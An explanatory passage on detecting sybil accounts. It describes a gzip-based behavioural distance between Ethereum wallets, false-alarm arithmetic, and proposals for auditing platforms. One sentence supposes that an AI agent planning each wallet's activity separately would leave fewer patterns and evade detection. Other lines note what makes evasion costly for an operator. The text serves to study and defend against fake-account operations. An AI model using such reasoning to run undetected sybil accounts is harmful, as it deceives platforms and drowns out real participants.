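Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, compare what wallets do instead. They turn each wallet's history into a string of symbols for the timing, structure and purpose of its transactions. They then compress two histories separately and together with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If C is the compressed size, the distance between histories x and y is

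(C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose each history compresses to 1,000 bytes. If the two compress together to 1,100 bytes, they share most of their patterns and the distance is 0.1. If they compress together to 1,900 bytes, the distance is 0.9.

In data on about 14,000 Ethereum wallets, two wallets from the list of known false users were usually more alike than two ordinary ones. This held about 84% of the time with the best encoding, after removing widely used contracts that make wallets look alike. The method can therefore flag suspicious wallets, but it isn't accurate enough to prove that a wallet belongs to a false user. The list of false users dates from 2022 and contains only accounts that someone had already caught. Most were probably running simple scripts, and an AI agent that planned each wallet's activity separately would leave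 fewer repeated patterns.

False alarms are a serious problem even for a good detector, because most accounts are honest. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 accounts are false, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 90 false accounts and 99 honest ones.

Those mistakes will affect some people more than others. If a cycling club emails its 40 members a model letter about Main Street, the council may receive 40 similar comments within an hour, some from the same office network. A detector could easily attribute them all to one operator. If the council counted the letters as one comment, it would ignore 39 residents, but if it counted them all, an operator could get the weight of 40 people by imitating a club. The council could settle the question by asking a few of the senders to confirm their identity, which would take much less work than checking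 every resident.

Schroeder and colleagues think detection should aim to make attacks more expensive and riskier, not to prevent them all, because attackers can adapt. Giving every account its own device, source of money and long history costs an operator more than varying the accounts' messages. Shared devices, shared funding and short histories are therefore more useful signals to a platform than similar messages, although honest members of one household may also share a device or a bank account.

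Platforms also have a reason not to search thoroughly for false accounts, which raise the activity figures that attract advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest requiring continuous monitoring with public audits. They also warn that attackers can misuse detection by accusing honest opponents of being bots. If a platform suspends accounts as soon as enough other accounts report them, an operator with many accounts could get real participants removed.
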